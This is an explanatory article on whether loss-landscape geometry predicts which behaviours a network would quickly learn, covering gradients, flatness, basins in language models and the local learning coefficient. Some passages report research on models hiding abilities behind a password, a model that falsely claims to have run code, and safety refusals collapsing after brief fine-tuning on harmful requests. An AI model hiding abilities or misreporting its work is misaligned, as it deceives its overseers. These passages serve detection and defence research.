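# Can loss-landscape geometry predict which behaviours a neural network could quickly learn?

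## What it means for a behaviour to be a short training distance away

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as an image or a stretch of text, into an output, such as a label or the next word. Its behaviour depends on its weights, adjustable numbers that run to millions in a small image classifier and billions in a language model. Together, the weights can be treated as a single point in a space with one dimension per weight. A loss function assigns each point a number, the error that a network with those weights would make on some set of data. If we treat this number as height, we get a terrain called the loss landscape, which is low where the network does well. A trained network sits at one low point. With a little more training, it will pick up some new behaviours readily and others hardly at all. Researchers have taken several approaches to finding out whether the shape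 of the terrain around that point reveals which behaviours the network would learn readily.

The usual way to train a network is gradient descent. The gradient of the loss, written ∇L(w), is the list of its slopes, one per weight, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent takes a small step the opposite way, computes the gradient again at the new point, and repeats:

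w_new = w_old − η ∇L(w_old)

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. In practice the computer estimates each gradient from a small random batch of examples, which makes the path noisier but greatly reduces the computation per step. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to new data, starting from the weights of an already trained network.

At the bottom of a valley in the loss landscape, the gradient is close to zero, so we can learn more about the surroundings from the curvature than from the slope. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. If the gradient at weights w is zero, moving the weights by a small displacement d raises the loss by about ½ dᵀHd. The loss rises steeply in some directions and barely changes in others, which are usually called flat.

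### Steps, examples and size of change

Training distance can be measured in several ways. *Predicting Training Time Without Training* (Zancato, Achille and colleagues, 2020) uses the number of optimisation steps needed to bring the loss on the new data below a threshold. Another measure is the number of distinct examples the training needs. A third is how much the weights have to change, measured either as the straight-line distance from the old weights to the new (the displacement itself is called a task vector) or as the number of weights that must be free to move.

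These counts can rank the same behaviours differently. Suppose a network multiplies three inputs by three weights, which all start at zero, and adds the results. Behaviour A is to answer 0.1 to the input (0.1, 0, 0), which requires w₁ = 1. Behaviour B is to answer 3 to both (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which requires w₂ = w₃ = 3. The loss is half the squared error, summed over the examples, and the learning rate η is 0.1. Reducing the loss by 99 per cent takes one example for A and moves the weights by about 0.9, while for B it takes two examples and moves them by about 3.8. A is therefore nearer in both number of examples and distance moved. But because A's input is small, each step removes only a thousandth of the remaining error, so A takes about 2,300 steps while B takes 22.

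Experiments on mathematical reasoning also show that a behaviour can be close when distance is measured in examples but further away when it is measured in training steps. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained a small language model on a single algebra or geometry problem in each run, rewarding it for correct answers. Training on one such problem raised its score on the MATH500 benchmark from 36.0% to 73.6%, which is about as short a distance as possible in examples. The gains took many more steps. The model mastered the training problem before step 100, but with one of the problems its average over six benchmarks rose another 9.9 points between step 500 and step 2,000, and every step involved 1,024 attempts at that problem. It is also unclear how much of the improvement is new reasoning, because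 for some of the problems most of the gain may come from the model learning to present its answers in the expected format.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, instead tried to make the change to the model as small as possible. They trained only 13 numbers (26 bytes), and a model with over seven billion weights went from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Training went through 7,500 problems three times, in about 350 batches of 64. The two results can be compared only loosely, since the models and tests differ, but the first used fewer examples and the second took fewer steps. The second is most notable for how few numbers training adjusted.

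The number of trained values doesn't show how large the change to the network is, because the 13 numbers act through fixed random matrices on layers throughout the network and can change a great many of its weights at once. The 76% figure also deserves some caution. The same paper separately reports 88.2% for the untrained model on the same benchmark, which suggests that prompting and grading account for a good part of the apparent jump.

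The distance depends on the training method as well as on the behaviour and the starting point. When Morris and colleagues trained the same 13 numbers with supervised fine-tuning (imitating written solutions, with no reward for a right answer), their model reached only 83%. They estimate that supervised fine-tuning needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

Some of these distances are probably so small because the model already had the ability. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, found that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning, and that training thousands to tens of thousands recovers 95 per cent. According to *Bits That Count*, a few bits of information from one example can be enough to bring out an existing ability,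 while teaching a new one to a comparable level takes orders of magnitude more.

### The current loss and the target loss

A question about a new behaviour involves two loss landscapes over the same weights. The current loss is the network's error on the data it has already learned. The target loss is its error on data that show the new behaviour. A network can be at the bottom of the current loss and still be on a slope of the target loss. Measuring the shape of one landscape can therefore easily lead to wrong conclusions about the other, as an example with two weights shows.

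Suppose the current loss is ½(100w₁² + w₂²) and the trained network is at its minimum, the origin. The Hessian is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, so the loss rises steeply along w₁ and gently along w₂. Let the target loss for a new behaviour be half the squared distance from the weights to some point t. For one new behaviour, t is at (1, 0), in the steep direction, and for another it is at (0, 1), in the gentle direction.

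Suppose first that we fine-tune on the target loss alone. Its gradient is w − t, so after k steps the weights are at (1 − (1 − η)ᵏ)t. With a learning rate η of 0.1, the weights cover 90 per cent of the distance to either target in 22 steps. The canyon wall doesn't slow progress towards the first target, because the current loss isn't part of the update. But reaching the first target does more damage, since the current loss there is 50, compared with 0.5 at the second.

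A developer who wants to keep the old behaviour might train on the sum of the two losses. The gradient of the sum is zero at the minimum, so 101w₁ = 1 for the first target and 2w₂ = 1 for the second. Training toward (1, 0) therefore ends at w₁ = 1/101, with 98 per cent of the target loss remaining, while training toward (0, 1) ends at w₂ = 1/2, with 25 per cent remaining. These results also depend on the weight given to the current loss. Reducing that weight to a hundredth moves the end points to w₁ = 1/2 and w₂ ≈ 0.99.

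The geometry of the current loss shows how much a change to the weights would worsen the old behaviour. It is relevant to learning the new behaviour only when the old one must be kept, and only to the extent that training enforces this. In a real network, the loss landscapes for the two behaviours come from one architecture and often from similar data, so they may well share some steep and flat directions. That doesn't follow from the definitions, though, and would have to be shown empirically in each case.

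Estimating how much a weight change harms the old behaviour is harder in practice than in the example, where the Hessian gives the exact answer. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) compared how well different measures of change predict forgetting in a small network trained on images. On a scale where 1 is perfect prediction, the plain sum of weight changes scored 0.34. A distance that weights each change by the Fisher information matrix, a common stand-in for the Hessian, scored 0.58. The best measure by far, at 0.96, used only the network's outputs, and measured how far they had shifted on the new task from those of the original network. That result may not generalise, because *Retaining by Doing* (2025) tested the same sort of output measure on language models and found a correlation of only 0.52 with the drop in performance on other tasks.

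Training may also fail to find a good solution that exists nearby. Okanohara (2026), in *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning Part II*, a purely mathematical paper, gives a minimal case in which updates can move only the first of two coordinates. The point (1, 0) is then reachable from the origin and (0, 1) is not, although both are the same distance away and their losses can have identical Hessians. A second example is closer to ordinary training. Suppose the old task requires z = 0 and the new one requires x + z = 1, so that (1, 0) satisfies both. Although nothing prevents training from reaching (1, 0), gradient descent from the origin on the new task alone, with the first coordinate learning at a fifth of the speed of the second, moves towards (1/6, 5/6) and loses most of the old behaviour's accuracy.

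Achille, Mbeng and Soatto (2018), in *Dynamics and Reachability of Learning Tasks*, had similarly distinguished the static distance between tasks from the ease of getting from one to the other, because fine-tuning real image classifiers can fail to reach even nearby tasks. Their measurements of fine-tuning time also show that going from a complex task to a related simple one, such as from a hundred categories of small images to ten, is generally easier than the reverse. An ordinary distance is the same in both directions, so no such distance can fully describe how easily a network trained on one task can learn another.

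### The slope of the target loss

If data for the new behaviour are available, the obvious measure is the gradient of the target loss at the current weights. One small step of gradient descent lowers the target loss by about η‖∇L‖², the learning rate times the squared length of that gradient. A longer gradient therefore means the loss falls faster at first, and computing the gradient requires no training.

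A fast start is all it means, though. Zancato and colleagues show why, by treating the network's outputs as a linear function of its weights near the starting point. With a squared-error loss and a small learning rate, the target loss after t steps is then

L(t) = Σₖ pₖ e^(−2ηλₖt)

Here the starting error splits into independent patterns across the training examples. The term pₖ is the amount of starting error in pattern k, and λₖ measures how strongly small changes to the weights move the outputs along that pattern. Error in patterns with a large λₖ vanishes almost at once, so the total training time depends on the patterns with a small λₖ. The starting gradient mostly reflects the patterns with a large λₖ.

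Which of two behaviours is closer can depend on how much of the loss training has to remove. Suppose that behaviour C has 90 per cent of its error in a pattern with λ = 1 and the rest in one with λ = 0.001, while all of D's error lies at λ = 0.1. C's starting gradient is three times as long as D's. At η = 0.1, C halves its loss in about 4 steps and D in about 35, the order one would expect from their starting gradients. But removing 99 per cent of the loss takes about 11,500 steps for C and about 230 for D.

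A long gradient can also mean that the target is far away. *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift* (2024) describes a simple linear model in which the gradient on new data grows with the distance between the current weights and the best weights for those data. Similarly, moving the target in the two-weight example from (1, 0) to (10, 0) makes the gradient at the origin ten times as long, but training then takes 44 steps instead of 22 to come within 0.1 of the target.

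The remedy is to use the whole spectrum of λ's, not just the slope. Zancato and colleagues did this for image classifiers pre-trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, computing the patterns from the gradients of individual training examples. Over a budget of 150 steps, their predicted training times were within 13 per cent of the true ones in 95 per cent of cases for plain gradient descent, and within 20 per cent for stochastic gradient descent. The predictions took a thirtieth to a forty-fifth of the computation needed for training. This is a good result for a local measurement, but the method needs labelled data for the new task, and the tasks were small, with five classes and at most 150 images each. The predictions were less accurate with higher learning rates, with larger datasets, and on a texture-recognition task unlike anything in ImageNet. In all these cases the network has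 to move further from its starting point. The linear model matched the network's outputs well even where the path it predicted through weight space was quite wrong.

### The rival: fine-tune briefly and look

The simple alternative to every measure in this field is to fine-tune the network briefly on examples of the behaviour and see whether it appears. Achille and colleagues described this as the default in 2018, and it is a strong one. *The Elicitation Game* trained language models to hide abilities unless the prompt contained a password, then tried several ways of bringing the abilities out without it. Fine-tuning worked better than giving worked examples in the prompt or writing the start of the answer for the model.

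Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, use short fine-tuning runs to measure how close a model is to a behaviour. They fine-tune for about 100 steps on blatant examples of the behaviour, let only a random fraction of the trainable parameters change, and compare the result with that of an unrestricted run. One model they tested was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an openly available language model that sometimes pretends to have run code. Ordinary test prompts did not reveal this, and only a very large automated search had found prompts that trigger it. When 5 per cent of the trainable parameters could change, fine-tuning produced 64 per cent as much pretending as the unrestricted run. For two behaviours that the search had not found in the model, lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs, the figure was zero.

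The restriction on how many parameters can change matters a great deal. When all the parameters could change, the model learned all three behaviours and the difference between them disappeared. When too few could change, it learned none. A poorly designed training trial can therefore be as misleading as a carelessly used gradient. Kane and colleagues also acknowledge that the method needs examples of the behaviour and a separate dataset for each candidate, and that they have not established how often it raises a false alarm or misses a real case.

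In *TuneAhead*, Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1,300 complete fine-tuning runs of one language model and tried to predict each run's final score on a broad knowledge test from its first 100 steps. Extending the early loss curve in a straight line gave a typical error of 7.43 percentage points, while a predictor based on the early slope of the loss gave 3.33. Combining many signals from those steps with descriptions of the dataset, such as its size and share of duplicates, reduced the error to 1.47. The same method had an error of 5.02 on a second model, for which they had fewer runs to learn from.

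One of the signals, a rough measure of flatness, was among the most influential. This is only modest evidence in favour of geometry, because a signal's influence inside a predictor doesn't show how much worse the predictor would do without it. The runs also differed in data and settings, and the outcome was a test score. Predicting how soon a particular behaviour will appear is a related but different problem.

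### When a measurement would still be worth having

A geometric measure first needs to take less compute than a short training trial, not just less than a full run. That is a high bar, because a 100-step trial in Luo and colleagues' set-up takes only about 8 minutes, compared with roughly 3 GPU-hours for a full run.

Prediction becomes more useful as the number of candidate behaviours grows, because each behaviour needs its own trial. *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance* (Achille, Paolini and colleagues, 2019) makes this point about earlier work that measured distances between tasks by fine-tuning a model for every pair, which is impractical for large collections. It describes an alternative that uses the Fisher information matrix to represent each task as a point in a space, and predicts the effect of fine-tuning from the positions of those points.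 If this worked, even crudely, it could help someone checking a model for thousands of possible bad behaviours decide which trials to run.

Training a model to see whether it learns a behaviour is sometimes undesirable, because a successful trial produces a model with the behaviour everyone hoped to avoid. Partly for this reason, *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes its predictions before any training, though it does not use geometry. Its system has a language model read the fine-tuning data and rate how strongly and how broadly the data push toward misbehaviour. It then combines these ratings with two base rates: how often each kind of failure has emerged in other models, and how often the model in question already misbehaves. Given one case where fine-tuning made a failure more common and one where it did not, the system ranks them correctly about 80 per cent of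 the time. Leading language models that were just asked the question scored between 48 and 65 per cent, where guessing gives 50. The outcomes came from multiple-choice tests, so they are only a proxy for what the models do in open conversation. The model's rate of misbehaviour before fine-tuning was the only signal taken from the model itself, and it did worse than guessing when used alone. To be useful, any measure of the starting model has to add information beyond what a careful reading of the data provides.

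The remaining case is the one where nobody has data for the behaviour, perhaps because nobody has thought of it yet. Without data, we can't run a trial or compute a target gradient. We can still find the flat directions of the current loss, but as the two-weight example shows, these are only the directions in which the network can move without losing what it already does, and we can't tell from them which behaviours lie along them.

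## Basin flatness and basin size

Even without data for a new behaviour, we can measure how the current loss changes around the trained network. The simplest measure is flatness, which is how little the current loss rises when the weights move slightly. A basin is a connected region around a solution in which the loss stays low, and a flat basin is a wide one. Researchers first became interested in flatness because flat solutions seemed to generalise better, making fewer errors on new examples of the same task. Two claims about how flatness affects further training are easy to confuse. One is that a flat basin makes new behaviours easier to learn, and the other is that it only makes old behaviours harder to lose.

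### The usual measures

Most measures of flatness come from the eigenvalues of the Hessian, which are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. The trace is their sum, and λmax is the largest. Other measures use the loss itself, so they still work at distances where the Hessian no longer approximates the loss well. We can add random noise to every weight and average the rise in loss, or search for the largest rise within some radius. The oldest measure is the volume of the basin.

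The table gives each measure's value at a minimum, using the two-weight loss from the previous section, ½(100w₁² + w₂²).

| Measure | Value near a minimum | In the two-weight example |
|---|---|---|
| Trace of the Hessian | tr(H) | 101 |
| Largest eigenvalue | λmax | 100 |
| Average rise under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ per weight | about ½σ² tr(H) | 0.505 for σ = 0.1 |
| Worst rise within radius ρ | about ½ρ² λmax | 0.5 for ρ = 0.1 |
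| Volume of the connected region where the loss rises by less than ε | depends on all the eigenvalues | 0.31 for ε = 0.5 |

The local learning coefficient, which the next section covers, describes how this volume shrinks as ε goes to zero. All five measures use only the current loss, so for a given network their values don't depend on the new behaviour.

### The rescaling objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues raised a basic problem with these measures in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017). Many networks contain ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. If we multiply all the weights into such a unit by a positive number α and divide the weights out of it by α, the network gives the same output for every input, but the flatness can change a great deal.

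Two networks can compute the same function and still differ in sharpness. Suppose a network with one ReLU unit and two weights, a and b, outputs b × max(0, ax) and is trained to output 1 for the input 1. For positive weights the loss is ½(ab − 1)², which is zero wherever ab = 1. The Hessian there has eigenvalues 0 and a² + b², so its trace is 2 at a = b = 1 and about 100 at a = 10, b = 0.1. The second network is about fifty times as sharp as the first, although both compute the same function.

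Dinh and colleagues proved that this holds generally for ReLU networks. Any minimum with a non-zero Hessian has an equivalent whose largest eigenvalue is as large as we like, and in deep networks rescaling can make many eigenvalues large at once. Volume fails because the valley of equivalent solutions never ends, so every basin has infinite volume. The worst rise in loss within a radius fails too, because we can shrink one layer until a step of the permitted length can set it to zero. In the example, the worst rise within a radius of 0.1 is about 0.01 at a = b = 1, but 0.5 at a = 0.1, b = 10.

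One reply is to measure curvature relative to the size of the weights. In the example, the curvature along a is b², and multiplying it by a² gives 1 at every solution. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proposes a normalised measure of this kind, and *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) proves that its version does not change when we rescale layers or single neurons in a ReLU network.

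Another reply is that weight decay, a common addition to training that penalises the sum of squared weights, favours one member of each family of equivalent networks. Among the positive solutions with ab = 1, for example, a² + b² is smallest at a = b = 1. Real training may stop before reaching that point. Still, nobody rescales networks this way by accident, and comparing flatness between networks trained with the same recipe is much safer than comparing it across architectures or sizes. Even then, flatness need not track generalisation. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports synthetic tasks on which both sharp and flat models generalise perfectly, and argues for interpreting sharpness in terms of the complexity of the learned function.

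The objection applies differently to further training. Generalisation depends only on the function a network computes, but gradient descent works on the weights, so two networks that compute the same function can learn at different speeds. For example, suppose we train the one-unit network to output 2 instead of 1, with a learning rate of 0.01. Removing 99 per cent of the new loss takes about 73 steps from a = b = 1, but only one step from a = 10, b = 0.1.

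In this example, the sharper network learns faster because its output responds more strongly to small changes in the weights. This advantage depends on the learning rate. At 0.4, the flat network also needs only one step, while the sharp one overshoots by a wide margin. Still, the example rules out any general law that flatter networks learn new behaviours in fewer steps.

### Random steps and chosen steps

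Measuring flatness with random noise can also understate how much a step of the same length could change a score, and the gap grows with the number of weights. Suppose that a score depends linearly on d weights and that its gradient has length 1. Adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every weight makes a step of length about σ√d. Only the part of that step along the gradient affects the score. This part has a typical size of σ and is as likely to lower the score as to raise it. A step of the same length along the gradient raises the score by about σ√d.

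The ratio between the two is √d, or about 31,600 for a network with a billion weights, because the random step spreads its length over a billion perpendicular directions and only one of them affects the score. Curvature can widen the gap further. For steps of equal length, the worst rise in a quadratic loss exceeds the average rise by a factor of λmax, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, divided by the mean eigenvalue. That factor is d if the loss curves in only one direction.

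A network can therefore tolerate a lot of random noise and still be very close to an unwanted behaviour. Fine-tuning follows the gradient of the target loss, which is neither a random direction nor the one that would most increase the current loss, so how much it damages old behaviours has to be measured.

### Basins in language models

In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared all three kinds of direction. They tested general knowledge, school mathematics, coding and the refusal of harmful requests, scoring each answer as a pass or a fail. When they moved the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights, in random directions, its scores stayed level at first and then collapsed as the moves got larger. Noise of 0.0015 per weight left mathematics at 0.84 and general knowledge at 0.76, the same as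 without noise. Coding was more fragile, falling from 0.88 without noise to 0.80 at 0.003 and to zero at 0.006.

They then used gradients to search for the most damaging direction, and every ability collapsed at the smallest distance they tried along it. Among fine-tuning directions, moving towards the developer's own long-context version of the model had much the same effect as moving at random, while the basin was narrower in the direction produced by fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. Ten steps of training on harmful requests gave a direction along which safety collapsed quickly but knowledge, mathematics and coding survived. The width of a basin therefore depends on both the ability and the direction.

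A few random directions might not represent the rest, so Chen and colleagues also ran a statistical test with 100,000 samples. They concluded with 99 per cent confidence that, at a noise level of 0.01, more than 90 per cent of directions leave the safety score of Qwen2.5-7B exactly unchanged. The noise level is uncertain, because the paper gives 0.003 in one place and 0.03 in another for what seems to be the same basin. The test also covers only randomly drawn directions, whereas fine-tuning follows a gradient, which could lead straight to an unsafe direction even if nearly all directions were safe.

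Their distance measurements show how misleading a basin radius measured with random noise can be. They put the radius at about 251, which is the typical length of the noise, or 0.003 times the square root of seven billion. Fine-tuning on Alpaca moved the weights by 3.14, and fine-tuning on harmful requests moved them by only 0.071. Judged by distance from the centre of the basin alone, training on harmful requests would look like the safest of these changes.

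Chen and colleagues also derive a guarantee that covers every direction, including the worst. It applies to a model that has random noise added to its weights. If that model scores p before fine-tuning, then after fine-tuning moves the weights by Δ it scores at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖Δ‖/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, a move of length 0.003 lowers the guaranteed score to 0.61, and a move of 0.01 lowers it to 0.02. Even the run on harmful requests moved seven times further than that. The guarantee is sound but too weak to cover ordinary fine-tuning, for the same reason as in the linear example: a worst-case radius scales with σ, while a random one scales with σ√d.

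The flat floor of the basin also depends on the scoring method. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 60 per cent and its nearest rival 30 per cent, and noise changes these to 50 and 40. The loss rises from 0.51 to 0.69, but the model still picks the right answer, so a pass-or-fail score doesn't change. When Chen and colleagues switched to a test based on probabilities, the flat floor disappeared and the landscape became smooth.

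They argue that the basin is more than an effect of thresholds, because noisy versions of the model refused a harmful request in different words each time. This shows that the model's output can change while its meaning stays the same, but the score still has a threshold, now between refusing and complying. Training uses the smooth loss, so a region that looks level in the scores can still slope towards a new behaviour.

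Basins also grew with model size. Among six Qwen2.5 models, the smallest, with half a billion weights, had no clear basin, while the basin of the largest, with 32 billion, was nearly twice as wide as that of the 7-billion model. This fits other evidence that large models tolerate small changes well, although comparing noise per weight across sizes is open to the rescaling objection. A wider basin need not make a large model slower to learn new behaviours. Chen and colleagues expect it to make learning faster, arguing that a larger basin with more weights leaves room for more new abilities. Their argument is about which solutions exist in the basin, and doesn't include an estimate of how many training steps are needed to find them.

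### Longer pretraining and growing sensitivity

More pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict general text, can make the model worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned saved checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, to follow instructions. The checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) was better before fine-tuning than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning, it was up to 3 per cent worse at following instructions and about 2 per cent worse on standard tests of reasoning and knowledge, roughly level with a checkpoint pretrained on only 1.5 trillion.

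They propose that growing sensitivity to changes in the weights is the cause. In controlled experiments, they trained small models of 15 to 90 million weights on between 4 and 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more harm the longer a model had trained. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate showed the same pattern. At first, further pretraining improved the models by more than it increased the damage, but eventually the added damage outweighed the improvement.

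A simple model of pretraining shows how this can happen. In a two-layer linear network, training learns features one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Learning a feature of strength s removes s² from the loss. But it also makes the network more sensitive to noise, which adds about 2dγ²s to the noisy network's loss, where d is the width of the network and γ is the size of the noise. If 2dγ² is 0.5, learning a feature of strength 2 lowers the noisy network's loss by 3, while learning one of strength 0.1 raises it by 0.04. Late in training only weak features are left, so learning each one slightly lowers the loss without noise but raises the loss with noise.

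Fine-tuning more gently limits the damage, but it can also limit what the model learns. When Springer and colleagues chose the learning rate that worked best for each new task, long pretraining still eventually worsened the old loss on four of six tasks and the new loss on two. They did not see this effect in OLMo models with seven billion weights, which they tested up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining.

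Chen and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this, since the basin of a model with 127 million weights widened during pretraining. The amount of training may explain the difference. That model was trained on roughly 160 tokens per weight, whereas the 30-million-weight model that Springer and colleagues focus on was trained on from about 130 to more than 4,000. Basins might widen early and become more fragile much later, though nobody has tested this by following one model through both stages.

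### Easier to learn, or only harder to lose?

The idea that flatness helps with new tasks owes much to *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022), which compared language models that had the same pretraining loss but did differently on later tasks. Two of the models each had 235 million weights and a pretraining loss of 3.20. The flatter one, with a Hessian trace of 8.0, scored 55.7 per cent on a new classification task, while the sharper one, with a trace of 19.3, scored 50.2 per cent. Larger models, and models trained for longer after the loss had stopped falling, were also flatter and scored higher.

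This result is a correlation, and the texts came from artificial generators simple enough for the models to reach almost the lowest possible loss, which models trained on web text rarely approach. Springer and colleagues say this is why their own results do not contradict the correlation. The sharper of the two models had also gone through training designed to hurt its performance on later tasks, which may have caused both its sharpness and its poor score. Most of the tests froze the network and trained only a simple classifier on its internal features, so a high score shows that the network already holds useful information, not that its weights would adapt quickly.

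*Nexus* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a recent successor, focuses on distance rather than flatness. It expands the loss on a new task around that task's nearest minimum. The pretrained model's excess loss is then half the squared distance to this minimum, multiplied by the curvature of the target loss along the way. Both the distance and the curvature depend on the target loss, so the flatness of the pretraining loss gives neither directly. The paper's optimiser makes the gradients from different training sources agree, to bring the minima of different tasks closer together. With nearly the same pretraining loss, a model with three billion weights improved by 15 per cent on the GSM8K word problems. The improvement came from a closer minimum, not a flatter loss. The result concerns what a model can do after pretraining, not how many further steps it would need to learn a new task.

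The case that flatness protects old behaviours is much stronger. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained small language models using methods that lead to flatter solutions, then fine-tuned them on new data. One method, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), takes a short step uphill before each update and uses the gradient from there, which steers training away from narrow valleys. When models with 60 million weights were fine-tuned on code to the same loss, pretraining loss rose by 0.1 for the model pretrained with SAM and by 0.5 for the one pretrained normally.

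Higher learning rates during pretraining had a similar benefit. In a direction with curvature λ, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ, so training cannot settle where λ is greater than 2/η. A high learning rate therefore keeps training out of the sharpest valleys. Reducing the rate only briefly, at the end of pretraining, also helped. Both changes could make the model slightly worse before fine-tuning but better afterwards.

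Watts and colleagues also looked at why the flatter models forget less. In the usual quadratic approximation, forgetting depends on how far fine-tuning moves the weights and on the curvature in that direction. SAM reduced the curvature, and the reduction in forgetting did not come from smaller weight changes. The approximation usually overestimated forgetting, especially at high fine-tuning learning rates, so it works better as a rough upper bound than as a prediction. It also requires knowing the direction in which the weights will move, which depends on the new data. Before fine-tuning, a developer can only make the basin flatter in general and hope that this includes the directions in which the weights will move.

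In a larger test, Watts and colleagues took a model with a billion weights that had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens and used SAM for a final 50 billion. This reduced forgetting by 31 per cent after fine-tuning on one set of mathematical problems, by 22 per cent on another, and by 35 per cent on general instructions. It did not reduce forgetting after fine-tuning on a collection of texts about music, so general flatness evidently does not protect equally against every kind of new training.

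To separate the two claims, we need to know how fast a flattened model learns. Chen and colleagues come closest to measuring this. They pretrained two versions of a model with 127 million weights, one normally and one with random noise added to the weights at every step, which widened its basin. They then fine-tuned both on Alpaca. Loss on the original text rose from 2.94 to 3.49 for the normal model, but only from 2.97 to 3.37 for the flattened one. Both learned the new data at nearly the same rate. The experiment covers only one small model and one new task, but the result is what we would expect if flatness protects old behaviours without making new ones quicker to learn.

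Even the protection depends on the basin being flat in the directions in which fine-tuning moves the weights. Chen and colleagues treat the damage from random noise as an upper limit on the damage from ordinary fine-tuning, but their measurements conflict with this. Noise of 0.01 per weight raised a normally trained model's loss on the original text from 3.05 to 3.13. Fine-tuning on mathematics raised it to 4.27, even though it moved the weights only a hundredth as far.

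Resistance to noise did not reliably rank the training methods either. A version of the model pretrained with random noise applied to its internal signals withstood noise in its weights much better than the normal model, with a loss of 3.87 against 6.08 at a noise level of 0.03. But after fine-tuning on mathematics, its loss on the original text was higher than the normal model's at the largest distances tested, about 11 against 7.

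Flatness can still indirectly help a model learn a new behaviour that relies on old abilities. Following instructions requires good language skills, so a model that loses some of those skills during fine-tuning may also follow instructions less well. This could explain why the longest-trained OLMo-1B checkpoint did worse on the task it was learning. When Springer and colleagues instead trained the checkpoints to answer questions about images, more pretraining kept improving the new skill even as some old skills deteriorated more.

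Flatness also matters when a developer limits how much a model may forget. The weights of a flatter model can change more before reaching the limit, and Watts and colleagues found that such a model could reach a lower loss on the new data for the same amount of forgetting. Someone who doesn't care about the old abilities, such as an attacker who wants a single harmful behaviour, has no such limit, so a flat basin gives little protection against them.

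## The local learning coefficient

Curvature only partly measures the size of a basin, because the loss around a trained network usually has no curvature in many directions. The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, still works in those cases. It describes how fast the volume of low-loss weights around a solution shrinks as we lower the loss threshold. The idea comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed to describe Bayesian learning in models where many different weights compute the same function.

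### The volume law

Take a minimum of the loss and a small ball around it. Let V(ε) be the volume of the weights in the ball whose loss is less than ε above the minimum. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define λ through Watanabe's result that, as ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

Here c is a constant and m, the multiplicity, is a positive whole number. If m is 1, the logarithm drops out and halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ. A small λ means the volume shrinks slowly, so many nearby weights are almost as good as the solution.

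| Loss | Volume where the loss is below ε | λ | Volume at ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | πε | 1 | 0.0003 |
| w₁²w₂², with both weights between −1 and 1 | 4√ε (1 + ½ log 1/ε) | 1/2, with m = 2 | 0.22 |
| w⁴, with one weight | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 0.20 |

In the first case, the good weights fill a disc of radius √ε. In the second, they form a cross along the two axes, where the loss is exactly zero, and the long arms of the cross produce the logarithm. In the third, they fill a short interval.

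The Hessian at the origin is zero in both the second and third cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them. This can also happen with losses that have the same number of weights. The two-weight loss w₁²w₂⁴, one of Lau and colleagues' examples, also has a zero Hessian at the origin, and its λ is 1/4.

The LLC also omits the size of the curvature, which the Hessian measures. If the loss curves upwards in all d directions, λ is d/2 however steep the curves are. The canyon from the earlier sections, ½(100w₁² + w₂²), therefore has the same λ as a round bowl, and its steepness affects only the constant c.

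Lau and colleagues prove that λ does not change under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates, so the rescaling objection to flatness does not apply to it. For example, in the one-unit network that outputs b × max(0, ax), λ is 1/2 at every positive solution with ab = 1. This invariance is a drawback for predicting further training, because the network learns a new output at very different speeds depending on which of these solutions it starts from.

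### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can measure a volume in millions of dimensions directly. Lau and colleagues instead sample weights near the solution w* and measure how much higher their loss is on average:

λ̂ = nβ (average of L(w) − L(w*)), with β = 1/log n

Here n is the number of training examples. The probability of sampling weights w is proportional to exp(−nβL(w) − ½γ‖w − w*‖²), so low-loss weights are more likely, and a larger γ keeps the samples closer to the solution w*. The number β is an inverse temperature, and lowering it lets the samples spread further. Lau and colleagues draw the samples using a version of gradient descent that adds random noise at every step.

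We can infer the exponent of a loss from its average because the average doesn't depend on the steepness, a. If we sample w with probability proportional to exp(−aw⁴), the average of aw⁴ is exactly 1/4 for any positive a. For a quadratic loss, the average is 1/2 per weight.

The estimator does well on models whose true λ is known from theory. Lau and colleagues found it accurate on deep linear networks, which only multiply matrices together, with up to 100 million weights. In a smaller test, *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) estimated λ for products of two matrices of rank r. Theory gives 100r − 0.5r², and the fitted curve had the right shape, but its coefficients were about 13 to 14 per cent too small.

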